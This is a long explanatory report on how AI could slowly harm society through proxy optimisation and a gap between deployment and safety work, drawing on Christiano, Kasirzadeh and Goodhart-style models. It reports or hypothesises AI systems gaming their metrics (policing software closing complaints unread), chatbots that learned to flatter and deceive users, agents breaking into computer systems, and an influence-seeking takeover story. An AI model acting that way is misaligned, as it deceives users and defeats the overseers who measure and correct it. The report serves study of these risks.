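# How AI could fail society over the next five to twenty years if safety and ethics work lags behind deployment

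## What these scenarios claim and the terms they use

Slow-failure scenarios for artificial intelligence (AI) describe how AI systems in everyday use could seriously harm a society over years or decades. Companies, public offices and individuals use AI to rank news, answer questions, screen job applicants or draft legal papers. In these scenarios, the systems do more or less what their builders set them to do, rather than turning against them. Harmful side effects accumulate, and the researchers and regulators who might catch them work more slowly than the companies deploying the systems.

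The scenarios have different authors and outcomes, but they share the claim that systems can cause large-scale harm in ordinary use, while working as built and without anyone intending the harm. Some people may still know about it. A company that has no wish to hurt teenagers may know that its video feed keeps some of them up until three in the morning, and run it anyway because the feed is profitable and a competitor's feed would do the same. Because the scenarios don't require a malfunction, the usual remedy for a dangerous technology, finding and replacing the faulty part, is of little use.

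The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of general-purpose AI and its dangers, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Most slow failures belong in the last category, which includes effects on labour markets and human autonomy.

### Five terms

An optimising system is software that selects outputs or actions to raise a score, whether or not it understands or wants anything. The most familiar example is a phone's video feed, which picks from thousands of videos the one it predicts the user will watch longest. A chatbot that learns from users' ratings is another example. An agent, which is a program that carries out a task in many steps on its own, also fits the definition when somebody gives it a sales target.

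The score is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of what they want. For example, viewing time stands in for benefit to the viewer. People used proxies long before computers, such as exam results for learning and reported crimes for actual crime. Proxies are mostly useful, because what they stand for is hard to count.

AI alignment is work on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. A chatbot that has learned from people's approval, for example, may praise a business plan when the user wants a candid answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes a broader view of misalignment, which includes goals that conflict with the intentions of "developers, users, or society more broadly" (quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals). The intentions of these three groups may themselves conflict. A program that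 sets rents, for instance, can do what the landlord intends while working against what society more broadly wants.

AI ethics work covers fairness, accountability, rights and the social effects of AI systems in use. When a bank uses software to screen loan applications, people in this field check whether it rejects creditworthy applicants from one neighborhood more often than those from another, ask who is responsible for its mistakes, and push for a way to appeal.

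Lock-in is a state in which people recognise that an arrangement is harmful but can no longer undo it without unacceptable harm or expense. For example, a town council might move benefit claims to an automated service, close its counters and lay off its caseworkers. Five years later, everyone at the town hall agrees that the service rejects people it should pay, but the records exist only in the vendor's format and nobody on the staff has ever assessed a claim by hand. The council could in principle go back to the old system, but that would take years, and claimants need money this month.

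### Where the idea comes from

The best-known early statement is a blog post of March 2019. Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, told two stories about what happens if alignment fails, and the first is the one that matters here. Machine learning makes trial and error enormously more powerful, he argued, and trial and error favours goals that people can measure over short periods, such as persuading a voter, over goals that they can't, such as helping the voter work out whom to vote for. His main addition is the lack of an alarm: people really do get richer for a while, and there may never be a moment at which everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. (His second story, about systems that seek influence for themselves, leads back to a takeover.)

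In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh brought gradual failure into the theory of risk. Kasirzadeh argued that many separate harms, each survivable alone, could combine into one that is not, because each disruption leaves a society less able to absorb the next. The journal version appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without people's labour and thought. As AI replaces that participation, the paper argues, people lose influence over all three, even if no AI system seeks power and each one is aligned with its designer's intentions.

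*How AI Destroys Institutions*, by the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025), applies the argument to particular institutions and to AI systems as they exist now. An institution here is a lasting set of roles and rules that people accept as legitimate, such as a court system, a university or a free press. The paper contends that current AI systems erode expertise, cut decision-making short and isolate people from each other, and that civic institutions cannot survive these losses. Hartzog and Silbey call these systems "a death sentence" for civic institutions, which is a much stronger claim than any in Kulveit and colleagues, who write about what could happen.

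These four works overlap but rest on different premises. Christiano's scenario depends on alignment going wrong. The scenario from Kulveit and colleagues does not, and Hartzog and Silbey's requires no further progress in AI. An objection that defeats one of them may therefore not apply to the others.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could not recover. Kasirzadeh uses the term "decisive" for the usual picture of this risk, an abrupt, large-scale event typically caused by a superintelligent system. In the standard example, a machine with the seemingly harmless goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Some writers make suddenness part of the definition. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who holds that a true existential catastrophe must be a single decisive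 moment.

Her alternative, accumulative risk, is a build-up of smaller disruptions that gradually weakens a society's resilience until a trigger, which can be modest, causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The disruptions come from many sources, and the harm from each at first spreads only through the part of society that uses the system involved. These harms then interact and amplify one another, reducing society's ability to recover. In a decisive catastrophe, by contrast, the effects of a single source reach every part of society quickly and in one direction.

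Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, illustrates the contrast with nuclear war and financial crises. The few people who control nuclear weapons could start a war on purpose, whereas no single bank brings about a financial crisis. In her account, decades of deregulation let banks hold less and less cash in reserve, and for a long time nothing happened, because a bank that ran short could borrow from another. Individual failures prompted no demand for stricter rules until reserves were too low everywhere. A medium-sized AI accident may likewise not alert people in time, because a system that is slowly losing resilience may absorb accident after accident and still look healthy. She recommends doing what central banks did, which was to test the resilience of the whole system with imagined shocks.

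One objection to the case for accumulative risk is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity carried on. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, and she points to how fast COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks travel further than they used to, but not that recovery would be impossible, and if anything it is a case of recovery. This weakness matters less for this report's question than for hers, because a breakdown that takes a generation to repair would count as a failure of society whether or not it was existential.

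Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is real and is a reason for better monitoring. That seems right, but she doesn't set the danger thresholds and leaves the computer simulations for later work. She offers a coherent causal route, illustrated by a thought experiment set in 2040, but no estimate of how likely it is. Her list of contributing harms is also wider than the common claim above, because it includes cyberattacks and other deliberate misuse. In a scenario like hers, the weakness can build up without anyone intending it, and an attacker can still trigger the final failure.

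### Why alignment and ethics work belong together

People often treat AI safety and AI ethics as rival fields. Kasirzadeh recalls an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to warn about AI. Hinton said his concerns "are different" from those of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, and he did not regard hers as existentially serious.

The dispute between AI safety and AI ethics researchers has some substance. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, reduce it to two arguments. Critics of safety work (the broader field around alignment) say that it devotes money, talent and attention to speculative disasters while AI already harms people, often people with little power. Critics of ethics work say that demands for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into something engineers can build. Both arguments reflect a disagreement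 about what causes failures. Safety researchers tend to trace them to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to trace them to the society that produced the data and chose the objective.

The two communities also tend to work separately, though their research appears to overlap. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. But they also classed 51% of authors with two or more papers as mixed, because their work matched keywords from both fields.

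Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score 3,536 AI safety and ethics papers on how far each engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Outright hostility appears rare, as only 32 papers attacked the other side, while 59 seriously tried to connect the two. The model's scores at first agreed only modestly with the researchers' own, but agreement improved after the researchers reviewed the disputed cases. The 95.4% figure measures silence about the other field, which need not mean a refusal to engage. A technical paper on noisy data that had no reason to mention fairness would also count as disengaged.

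Safety and ethics research meet over values. About three in ten connecting papers deal with moral reasoning in AI systems, as do about three in ten hostile papers, but only one in ten disengaged papers do. Ethics researchers ask whose values a system should follow, and safety researchers have methods for making it follow them, so the work needs both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no connecting papers on technical robustness.

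On the accumulative view, catastrophe can build up from smaller harms as well as come from a single event caused by a superintelligent machine. This gives safety and ethics researchers a reason to work together, because a harm such as unfair hiring may be part of how a catastrophe starts. If only the single event were possible, unfair hiring would be a separate problem, and it would make sense to rank the two and fund the bigger one. Suppose a hiring program scores applicants by their likeness to past employees. An alignment researcher will see a poor proxy for "good at the job", and an ethics researcher will see people who lose work for no good reason and have nobody to complain to. If neither gets the program fixed, some of those people will stop trusting employers and the public bodies that allowed it, which could make it harder for a government to get their cooperation in a larger crisis.

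This holds only to the extent that the small harms contribute to the large one. Kasirzadeh grants that not every social harm has existential implications, and nobody has measured which ones do. Her view also doesn't settle the argument about funding, because research budgets are finite and a funder who fully accepts her view must still choose between a fairness audit and a study of deceptive models.

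### The window and the four paths

The period runs from 2031 to 2046, five to twenty years from now. The scenarios exclude a sudden takeover by AI systems and deliberate misuse to kill large numbers of people, for instance with an engineered pathogen, because these dangers have different causes and call for different warning signs. Their exclusion does not mean they are unlikely. ASIS International reports from the 2026 survey that experts disagree widely about loss of control, with some finding it implausible and others finding it likely enough to worry about.

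The slow phase might not last through the five-to-twenty-year window. In the comments under his post, Christiano conceded that his first story was misleading in one respect, because to an onlooker the period it describes "could be pretty brief" before far more powerful systems arrived. Carl Shulman replied that this halfway state would be unstable. He thought people with reasonably well-aligned AI would use it to undo things like manipulative feeds, while those who had lost the power to do so would soon lose everything else. If Shulman is right, a decade of harm that stays at about the same level should be rare.

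The possible courses of events fall into four paths. The sorting is this report's own, and none of the authors above uses it.

- On the correction path, people notice harms and reduce them faster than new ones arise.
- On the chronic-harm path, harms persist and people fight over them, but institutions can still withdraw or change the systems.
- On the loss-of-influence path, people and institutions can no longer in practice withdraw or redirect the systems they depend on.
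- On the breakdown path, weakened systems fail together after a shock.

Christiano's first story and gradual disempowerment both end in loss of influence, and Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk ends in breakdown. Shulman's doubt is mainly about chronic harm, which he would expect to end fairly soon in either correction or loss of influence.

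## How safety and ethics work falls behind deployment

Which of the four paths a society takes depends partly on how soon people find out what AI systems are doing to them and how soon they can act on it. The deployment gap is the difference between how widely people use AI and how much authority they give it, on one side, and how well they have tested, understood and regulated its effects, on the other. One benefits office that lets a program close claims may add more to the gap than a hundred million people asking a chatbot for recipes, because the program has authority over people's benefits.

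### Three delays

Safety and ethics work falls behind deployment because of three delays, and people keep using AI systems during all of them. After a company releases a system, outside researchers need months to test what it can do. They may then need years to learn how it affects a profession or the people who consult it every day. After that, legislators have to agree on a rule, and companies usually get time to prepare before it takes effect.

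Meanwhile, the systems keep changing. Suppose, for illustration, that testing takes six months, understanding another three years and rule-making two more, and that companies replace their models every six months. The rule would then arrive eleven models late. How much this matters depends on the rule. A safety limit tuned to one model would be useless by then, but a right to have a person review a refused loan would still apply, whichever model was used.

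Competition lengthens each delay. A company that gives outsiders three months to test a new model before release also gives its rivals three months, so it has a reason to release first and leave the testing until afterward. Companies also hold the data that would show long-term effects, and they have commercial reasons to keep it private. Policymakers have little access to information about how developers test and monitor their systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as cited in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*.

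Governments also compete for investment. A country that regulates early may lose it to one that waits, and industry lobbyists tell legislators so. Some rules would also benefit the largest companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for regulations that keep competitors out. That suspicion slows rule-making even when the safety concern is genuine.

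### A careful test of old models

A trial of chatbots in a biology laboratory shows how the first two delays arise. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, outscore experts on some written tests of biological knowledge, which led to the worry that they could help an amateur make a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this worry in the laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly split 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

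Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that imitate the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no laboratory instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items.

Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real benefit, and some results suggested one. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that chatbots multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance)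 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session on 22 August 2025. By then the companies had released newer models. A regulator reading the literature that week had two kinds of evidence. The written tests were quick to run on any new model, but their results had suggested more danger than the trial found. The trial measured the right thing, but in models that were already out of date, so its results can't show whether the newer models help more.

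Learning about social effects takes longer still, and rapid adoption makes it harder because researchers need a comparison group that doesn't use AI. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots for their internet-only group, both on the participants' laptops and on the network, but four of the 76 still reported occasional use of AI tools. Researchers could not maintain such a block on half of a profession for ten years.

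### Harm that builds up over repeated use

Faster tests alone would not close the gap, because a test that marks one answer at a time can pass a system that does harm over a year. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) call this trajectory neglect in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. They define it as occurring when safety assessments prioritize vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents and underestimate harms that depend on a history of use.

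In one hypothetical case, a person keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and free of prohibited content, so a reviewer could approve every one. But over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the person accepts, and the person finds it harder to consider others. Similarly, a slight bias in an office program's recommendations can seem tolerable in each case but skew thousands of decisions in the same direction.

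Li and colleagues give several reasons why assessors miss such harm. A tester can copy a dangerous answer and show it to a colleague, but a user's gradual loss of confidence in their own judgement produces no single output to show. Causes are also hard to establish, because someone who grows lonelier while using an assistant may be lonelier because of it, or may have turned to it out of loneliness. Researchers also have to choose what to measure, for how long and against what baseline, and an average can hide a group that does badly. Testing with longer conversations helps only if the tester looks at more than the final answer.

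This is a position paper, and the evidence behind it is thin. Li and colleagues take their mechanisms from research on social media and propose investigating them in chatbots. They grant that the studies they cite don't establish the whole chain from agreeable replies to harm. They are right that a harm with low visibility may still be significant, but that doesn't show that the harm is large. They make a stronger case for a narrower point, that a clean record on single outputs is not enough to show that a system is safe to use every day.

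The main objection is that following users for months is expensive and may delay useful products. Li and colleagues would base the amount of evidence required on the tool's role, so a tool for one isolated task would need far less study than a permanent personal adviser. Privacy seems the harder problem, because somebody has to keep and examine a record of a person's most private conversations to spot a harmful pattern. Li and colleagues warn that this could itself become a form of surveillance.

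### How far AI use has spread

OpenAI said on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying customers, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* cites company figures showing that ChatGPT passed one billion weekly users in August and reached 1.2 billion by late September. Growth may have slowed during the autumn, or OpenAI may not have updated a round number. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) presents usage data showing that people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time.

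The US Census Bureau runs the best regular survey of AI use by businesses, asking a large rotating sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early autumn 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. This was slightly more than firms had planned, since 20% to 23% of them said between December and May that they expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that the share is about 41% among firms with 250 or more employees.

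The series has two breaks. In November 2025 the Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions", a change that the Federal Reserve (2026) flags in its charts. In October 2026 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence", because a presidential order had told federal agencies to adopt that term. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that in the next results "do not know" answers jumped from 9.6% to 13.9% and yes answers fell 0.4 points to 24.2%. Nobody has shown that the new wording caused the jump, and until somebody settles the matter, the dip in yes answers means very little.

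*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms use AI. But the executives averaged only an hour and a half of use a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. This suggests that businesses have adopted AI faster than they have given it authority, which leaves testers and regulators some time to catch up.

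Agents could use up that time quickly. OpenAI's personal agents, which it calls dots, run continuously and act without a prompt. They watch a user's email and calendar, browse on their own remote computer and, with permission, sign in to the user's accounts, though the user still confirms every payment. OpenAI introduced them in September 2026 and had extended them to its $20-a-month plan by December, Mediasat reports. They are on by default in Enterprise customers' workspaces.

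Most organisations still seem cautious about agents. *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (The Tribune) reports that only 18% of small-business owners in an August 2026 Goldman Sachs survey used them. *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* (Sostav, a Russian trade site) covers a Tata Consultancy Services survey of more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries. Just 10% of their organisations let agents make decisions across several business functions without human approval. Neither sample represents business at large, and Tata has IT services to sell, but both surveys suggest that unsupervised agents are still the exception.

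### How much effort goes into safety and ethics

Data on AI safety and ethics work are far poorer than data on deployment. There are no reliable, regular figures for how many people do this work, how much companies spend on it, or what share of AI research it makes up. This is partly because the work is hard to define. An engineer who stops a chatbot from inventing legal cases makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company can count the salary as either safety spending or product development.

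Paper counts are the usual substitute for figures on staff and money. The conference papers that Roytburg and Miller mapped show a sizeable research community, but not whether it is growing as fast as the rest of AI research. They also leave out companies' unpublished work. Even perfect figures on staff or money would not show whether the effort was sufficient, because that depends on how much harm there is to prevent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found only limited systematic data on how common or severe the harms are for the vast majority of risks.

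Outside bodies grade the leading AI developers on their safety practices. According to Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, companies that deploy agents get much less scrutiny, although they decide how much an agent may do by default and what safeguards come with it. Simons and colleagues developed indicators for such decisions and tested them on Microsoft's public documents. This is a reasonable start, but public documents are better evidence of a company's promises than of its actions.

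The Goldman Sachs survey is a rough guide to firms that use AI but don't build it. The Tribune's *AI adoption reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that about 74% of the owners using AI had no formal policy on how their employees may use it. The 2,473 respondents had all been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they may be better prepared than most. A bakery with four employees can probably do without a written policy, but an accountant's office that feeds client records to a chatbot should have one.

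### Rules and promises

Several binding rules on AI have not yet taken effect. The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028. In the United States, Illinois will not require AI audits until 2028.

The US federal government has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). They promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, outside auditors to check the team's work, and an independent board committee to act on the auditors' findings. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally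 binding".

On 3 December the companies added deadlines to the accord. They agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that in late September the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

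If the companies keep to these dates, outside auditors will be at work about three months after the signing, much sooner than legislation usually allows. But unlike a law, the agreement is a promise that the companies can drop. The controls also cover only cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to computer systems in unintended ways. A company could comply fully while its products made hiring less fair or the public worse informed.

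Existing law already binds everyone, so it could shorten the wait for rules. Baker Botts reports that the FTC has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possibly unfair or deceptive practices, and that a federal task force is considering whether current liability law can hold AI companies to account. Such cases still depend on someone showing what harm a product did and to whom, which is difficult when the harm develops slowly.

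### How the gap changed in 2026

Some of this year's events suggest that safety work is falling further behind deployment. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported. The company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Competition weakened a safety commitment at a company that had made safety part of its identity. Over the summer, AI agents broke into computer systems several times. In the best-known case, in July, a large number of agents gained access to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. If a developer learns what its agents will do from a break-in at another company, its testing and containment have already failed.

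Even a market leader can evidently pause training despite competition. OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, according to Axios, and in September it stopped training its most capable models after more trouble with agents, the Associated Press reported. But the company acted after the incidents, chose the scope and length of each pause itself, and launched dots in the same month as the September pause.

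AI may also speed up safety work. Developers already use AI systems to supervise other AI systems and run safety evaluations, and researchers are trying to automate more of the work on alignment. This could cut testing from months to days, if people can still verify the results. It would help much less with studying social effects, because researchers would still have to wait ten years to learn how a decade of using a personal agent affects someone's judgement.

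Companies and the White House responded within months to a break-in that everyone could see. Gradual harms drew no comparable response, and the EU postponed the duties that address some of them. The gap between deployment and safety and ethics work therefore probably narrowed in 2026 for sudden, visible failures but kept widening for slow ones.

### Series that measure the gap

Two of the data series below track deployment. The third is a weak but usable indicator of whether firms that use AI have any rules for it.

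| Series | Publisher | Latest value | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | US Census Bureau | 24.2% (19 October to 1 November 2026) | Every two weeks |
| Weekly ChatGPT users | OpenAI | Over 1.2 billion (2 December 2026) | Irregular, when the company chooses |
| AI-using small-business owners with no formal policy on employee use | Goldman Sachs | 74% (August 2026) | Roughly yearly survey |

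Together, the Census and Goldman Sachs figures show how fast safeguards would have to spread. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expects about 45% of firms in its members to use AI by the end of the decade, up from 20.3% in 2025, according to Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному*. Suppose that adoption among US firms also reaches 45%, and that 74% of all US firms using AI lack a policy for it, which is a generous assumption given the sample. About 18% of all US firms would then be using AI without a policy today. To keep that share from growing as adoption rises to 45%, the proportion of AI users without a policy would have to fall from 74% to about 40%.

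## What happens when a system optimises a stand-in for what people want

Long delays in testing and rule-making matter more because AI systems optimise proxies for what people want, and a system can do harm simply by being very good at raising its proxy. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975. The usual wording is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

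In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives the example of a university department that measures research success by counting publications. At first its research improves. But the staff have limited time, and eventually they publish many variations of the same paper, so the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

People have lived with Goodhart's law for a long time, so anyone who thinks AI will make it a danger to society has to explain why its effects would get worse.

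### Christiano's argument

Christiano offers an explanation in the first of his two stories. Trial and error favours whatever people can measure quickly, and AI can search through far more strategies than people can. For example, a program that advises clients can learn to make them feel less uncertain much more easily than it can learn to increase their knowledge of the world.

At first everyone benefits. But as the systems improve, the proxies they optimise gradually diverge from what people want. Companies that once profited by serving customers start to profit by manipulating them and capturing regulators. Police forces keep complaints down by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Investors who want to use their profits to change the world end up with advisers who only persuade them that they have done so.

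People notice some of this and repair it by improving a proxy or banning the worst methods. But as the systems become more complex, so do the repairs, until people can no longer work them out unaided and leave that to trial and error too. Suppose a city learns that its policing software has cut complaints by closing them unread. The city bans this and starts surveying residents about whether they feel safe. The software then raises the survey scores by keeping burglaries out of the news. Eventually the city buys a second program to detect when the first is gaming its measures, and judges it by how few scandals reach the council, which leaves the council with three measures but still no knowledge of how much crime there is.

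In Christiano's last step, millions of systems pursuing simple goals together hinder attempts at large-scale reform. A country that slows down on its own falls behind economically and militarily.

Most of these steps already happen in institutions without AI. The argument depends on the claim that repairing the proxies will become too hard for human judgement, and Christiano offers little evidence for this beyond the growing complexity of the systems. If people can't keep repairing their proxies, the result is loss of influence. If they can, the result is a long series of scandals and reforms, which would fit the correction path or the chronic-harm path.

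### A model with limited resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out mathematically when the pursuit of an incomplete proxy must end badly. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and people want more of each. The model has four other parts:

- U(s) is the true value of a state. It rises whenever any attribute rises.
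- C(s) is the cost of a state, which also rises with every attribute. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are affordable, so at some point more of one thing means less of another.
- bₖ is the floor of attribute k, the lowest level to which it can fall.
- The proxy depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and rises with each of them.

All three functions are continuous, meaning they have no sudden jumps. The system changes the world bit by bit until the proxy is as high as it can go.

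If the system settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends up at its floor (sₖ = bₖ for each omitted k). If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the system could reduce it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the system would not yet have settled.

This need not be a disaster, because the floor might be quite comfortable. The main theorem concerns how bad things can get. Its condition is that for every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact. Here, that means the set includes its own edges and is bounded, so going far enough in any direction leads to a state that either breaks the constraint C(s) ≤ 0 or has a true value below u. The condition holds if and only if, for every such proxy and every u, however low, the system will eventually bring true value down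 to u or below, provided that an attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, because community well-being is extremely hard to measure. When they ran the model, true value rose, levelled off and then fell. It ended below its starting point whichever two of the four attributes they put in the proxy.

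### A worked example

In a smaller, invented example, three attributes, a, b and c, share a budget of 9, and none can fall below zero. True value is √a + √b + √c, so people gain more from the first unit of each attribute than from the ninth. The proxy is √a + √b, because nobody has found a way to measure c. The system starts at (1, 1, 7) and moves resources from c to a and b, keeping a and b equal.

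| a and b, each | c | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2.00 | 4.65 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.83 | 5.06 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 4.5 | 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

The proxy rises at every step. True value also rises at first, because c started with more than its share of the budget, and peaks at (3, 3, 3). It then falls to 4.24, lower than it was before the system began.

A system that optimised all three attributes could take exactly the same route from (1, 1, 7) to (3, 3, 3), where it would stop. Until then, nobody could tell the two systems apart by their results, so early success is no evidence of later safety. Comparing the present with the past would not help much either, because true value stays above its original 4.65 until c has fallen to about 0.2, by which time the system has made 97% of its changes.

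The same curve has appeared outside made-up examples. Neth notes that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found it in 2023 when they trained AI systems against a simplified model of the reward.

### When a proxy does harm

The theorem doesn't cover the worked example, because true value there can't fall below zero, and the compactness condition excludes any case in which value has a lower limit. Neth considers this a serious flaw. Proxies can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

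He also objects that the theorem guarantees harm only if the floors are low enough, and they may not be. In his example, the two attributes are happiness and beauty, and the proxy counts only happiness. From a low enough starting point, a system that pursues happiness alone leaves people better off, because beauty reaches its floor before the losses outweigh the gains.

Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. Let s₀ be the state of the world today. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute k is now above its floor and U(s₀) > U(s) for every feasible state s in which k is at its floor. In other words, people already have some of a thing that the proxy omits, and no feasible gain in other things would make up for losing all of it. If so, fully optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

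The worked example meets this condition. With c at zero, the highest possible true value is 4.24, less than the 4.65 at the start. But if the system had started from (0.25, 0.25, 8.5), where true value is only 3.92, even the final state would have been an improvement. An incomplete proxy can be much better than nothing in a place that badly lacks what the proxy measures. A poor country that pursues economic growth and little else may be an example.

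In Neth's worked example, pursuing the proxy to the end leaves true value 0.40 lower than at the start and 0.95 lower than in the best possible state. The second figure is also the most that people should be willing to give up to find out how to measure c and pursue true value instead.

Actual Balance seems plausible for many of the things people care about, but economic growth could undermine it. The model's budget is fixed, but AI may make societies much richer. If the budget in the worked example grew by 20%, to 10.8, the system would still reduce c to zero, yet true value would end at 4.65, where it began. With more growth, people would end up better off than they started. Growth can make up for the loss only because a and b can substitute for c. If true value were a × b × c, losing all of c would reduce it to zero, however rich everyone became. So the argument is strongest for things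 that money can't replace, such as courts that people trust.

The results also concern only the long run. Neth points out that nobody can say how fast a system will reach its final state without further assumptions about how it gets there. The model therefore gives a reason to expect harm eventually, but does not show whether to expect it by 2046.

### Would people correct it in time?

Nobody intervenes in the model, but real people do, and the LessWrong post *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* uses a story about George Dantzig to argue that they usually do so early. In the late 1940s, Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to find the best solution to a large class of problems. He later used it to plan his own diet, and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods,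 and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

According to the post, this is normal. People try a new method on everything, find out where it fails and stop using it there. Computers have spread through most of working life since then without making people forget about love, honour or justice.

Dantzig, however, had two advantages that users of an AI system may lack. He could tell that the answer was absurd, because everyone knows roughly what a meal looks like, and he saw the computer's recommendation before acting on it, so he was free to ignore it. A feed or an agent acts first, and people learn of the effects afterward. Whether people correct a proxy in time therefore depends largely on what it omits. They will quickly notice a shortage of food, but may take longer to notice a gradual decline in how well teenagers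 concentrate.

Another question in the critique was why, if the problem was real, there was so little sign of it at the end of the 2010s, when machine learning was already widely used. That was a fair question then, but there is now more evidence, some of it stronger than the rest. For instance, Neth cites studies in which chatbots trained on people's ratings learned to flatter and deceive users because users liked it.

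Another doubt in the critique is why measurement should matter more than machine learning's other limits, such as its need for huge amounts of data or its weakness at working out causes. The best answer is that those limits make a system worse at its task, so people notice them and want them fixed. A bad proxy, by contrast, lets a system succeed at the wrong task. Better technology will probably reduce the need for data, but by itself it only helps systems pursue a bad proxy more effectively.

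In the comments under Christiano's post, Tobias Baumann noted that people and organisations also chase what is easy to measure, and that a system with general intelligence should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that AI doesn't have to be worse at hard-to-measure goals. He was describing existing machine learning, which mostly means trying things and doing more of what works, and he thought that getting past this would in some sense require solving alignment. Rohin Shah was more hopeful. He expected people to use AI to improve their own reasoning, so that human judgement wouldn't stay as weak as it is in Christiano's story. This seems a real possibility, but it requires systems that help people find out what is true, which is one of the hard-to-measure goals in Christiano's list.

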